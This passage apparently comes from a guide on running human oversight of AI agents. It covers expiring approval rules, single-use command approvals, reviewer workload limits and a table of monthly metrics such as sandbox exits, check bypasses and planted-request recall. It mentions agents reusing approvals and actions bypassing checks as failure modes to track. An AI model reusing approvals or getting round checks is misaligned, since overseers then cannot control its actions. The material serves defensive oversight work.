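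Emergency rules need an expiry date. After a bad incident, a manager might order prompts for every action outside the sandbox. The rule costs $6,000 if it ends after 30 days. If nobody remembers to remove it, it costs $72,000 a year, and developers learn to approve prompts without reading them. Anyone who wants to extend the rule should have to show what it has caught. Thurgood's policy includes a review date just under a year after its approval.

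Temporary permissions should expire too. In *Containing the Autonomous Operator*, an approval covers one command with its exact settings and then lapses, so an agent can't reuse it for something else.

### Figures to watch each month

*Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) recommends setting a maximum workload for each human reviewer and tracking how long requests wait, how long reviewers spend on them, and how many planted errors they catch. When the workload exceeds the maximum, the team should slow the agents, pause less important ones or add reviewers. The 72 careful reviews take six hours a month, so a team whose agents double their output should plan for 12 hours.

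| Figure | Value in the budget | When to act |
|---|---|---|
| Actions leaving the sandbox | 7,200 | It rises faster than the amount of work: adjust the sandbox for routine commands |
| Dangerous actions, blocked or found later | 3.6 | The average stays below 1.3: drop careful review |
| False stops | 29 | The same harmless command keeps appearing: give the reviewer model the missing information |
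| Actions that bypass the checks | 0% | Any lasting rise: each point costs about $159 a month |
| Planted requests caught in careful review | 80% | Below 29%: change the review or stop paying for it |
| Time per careful review | 5 minutes | It falls sharply: check whether people still read the requests |
| Largest loss the agents' credentials allow | $168,000 | The company couldn't absorb it: remove the permission |

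Some of these figures vary too much to judge from a single month. With an average of 3.6 dangerous actions a month, any number from one to seven is normal, so the team should use a running average. Planted requests are a quicker way to measure reviewers' recall. If reviewers catch 16 out of 20, their true recall is probably between 56% and 94%, well above the 29% they need. The 20 reviews cost $167.

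*Beyond Code Generation* suggests also comparing the cost of checking and repairing agents' work with the cost of producing it. A high ratio may mean that the work is risky, the agent is producing poor changes or the checks are inefficient, while a low one may mean that people have stopped checking. The team should therefore look at the ratio alongside the number of planted requests caught, and lower the ratio only while that number holds steady.
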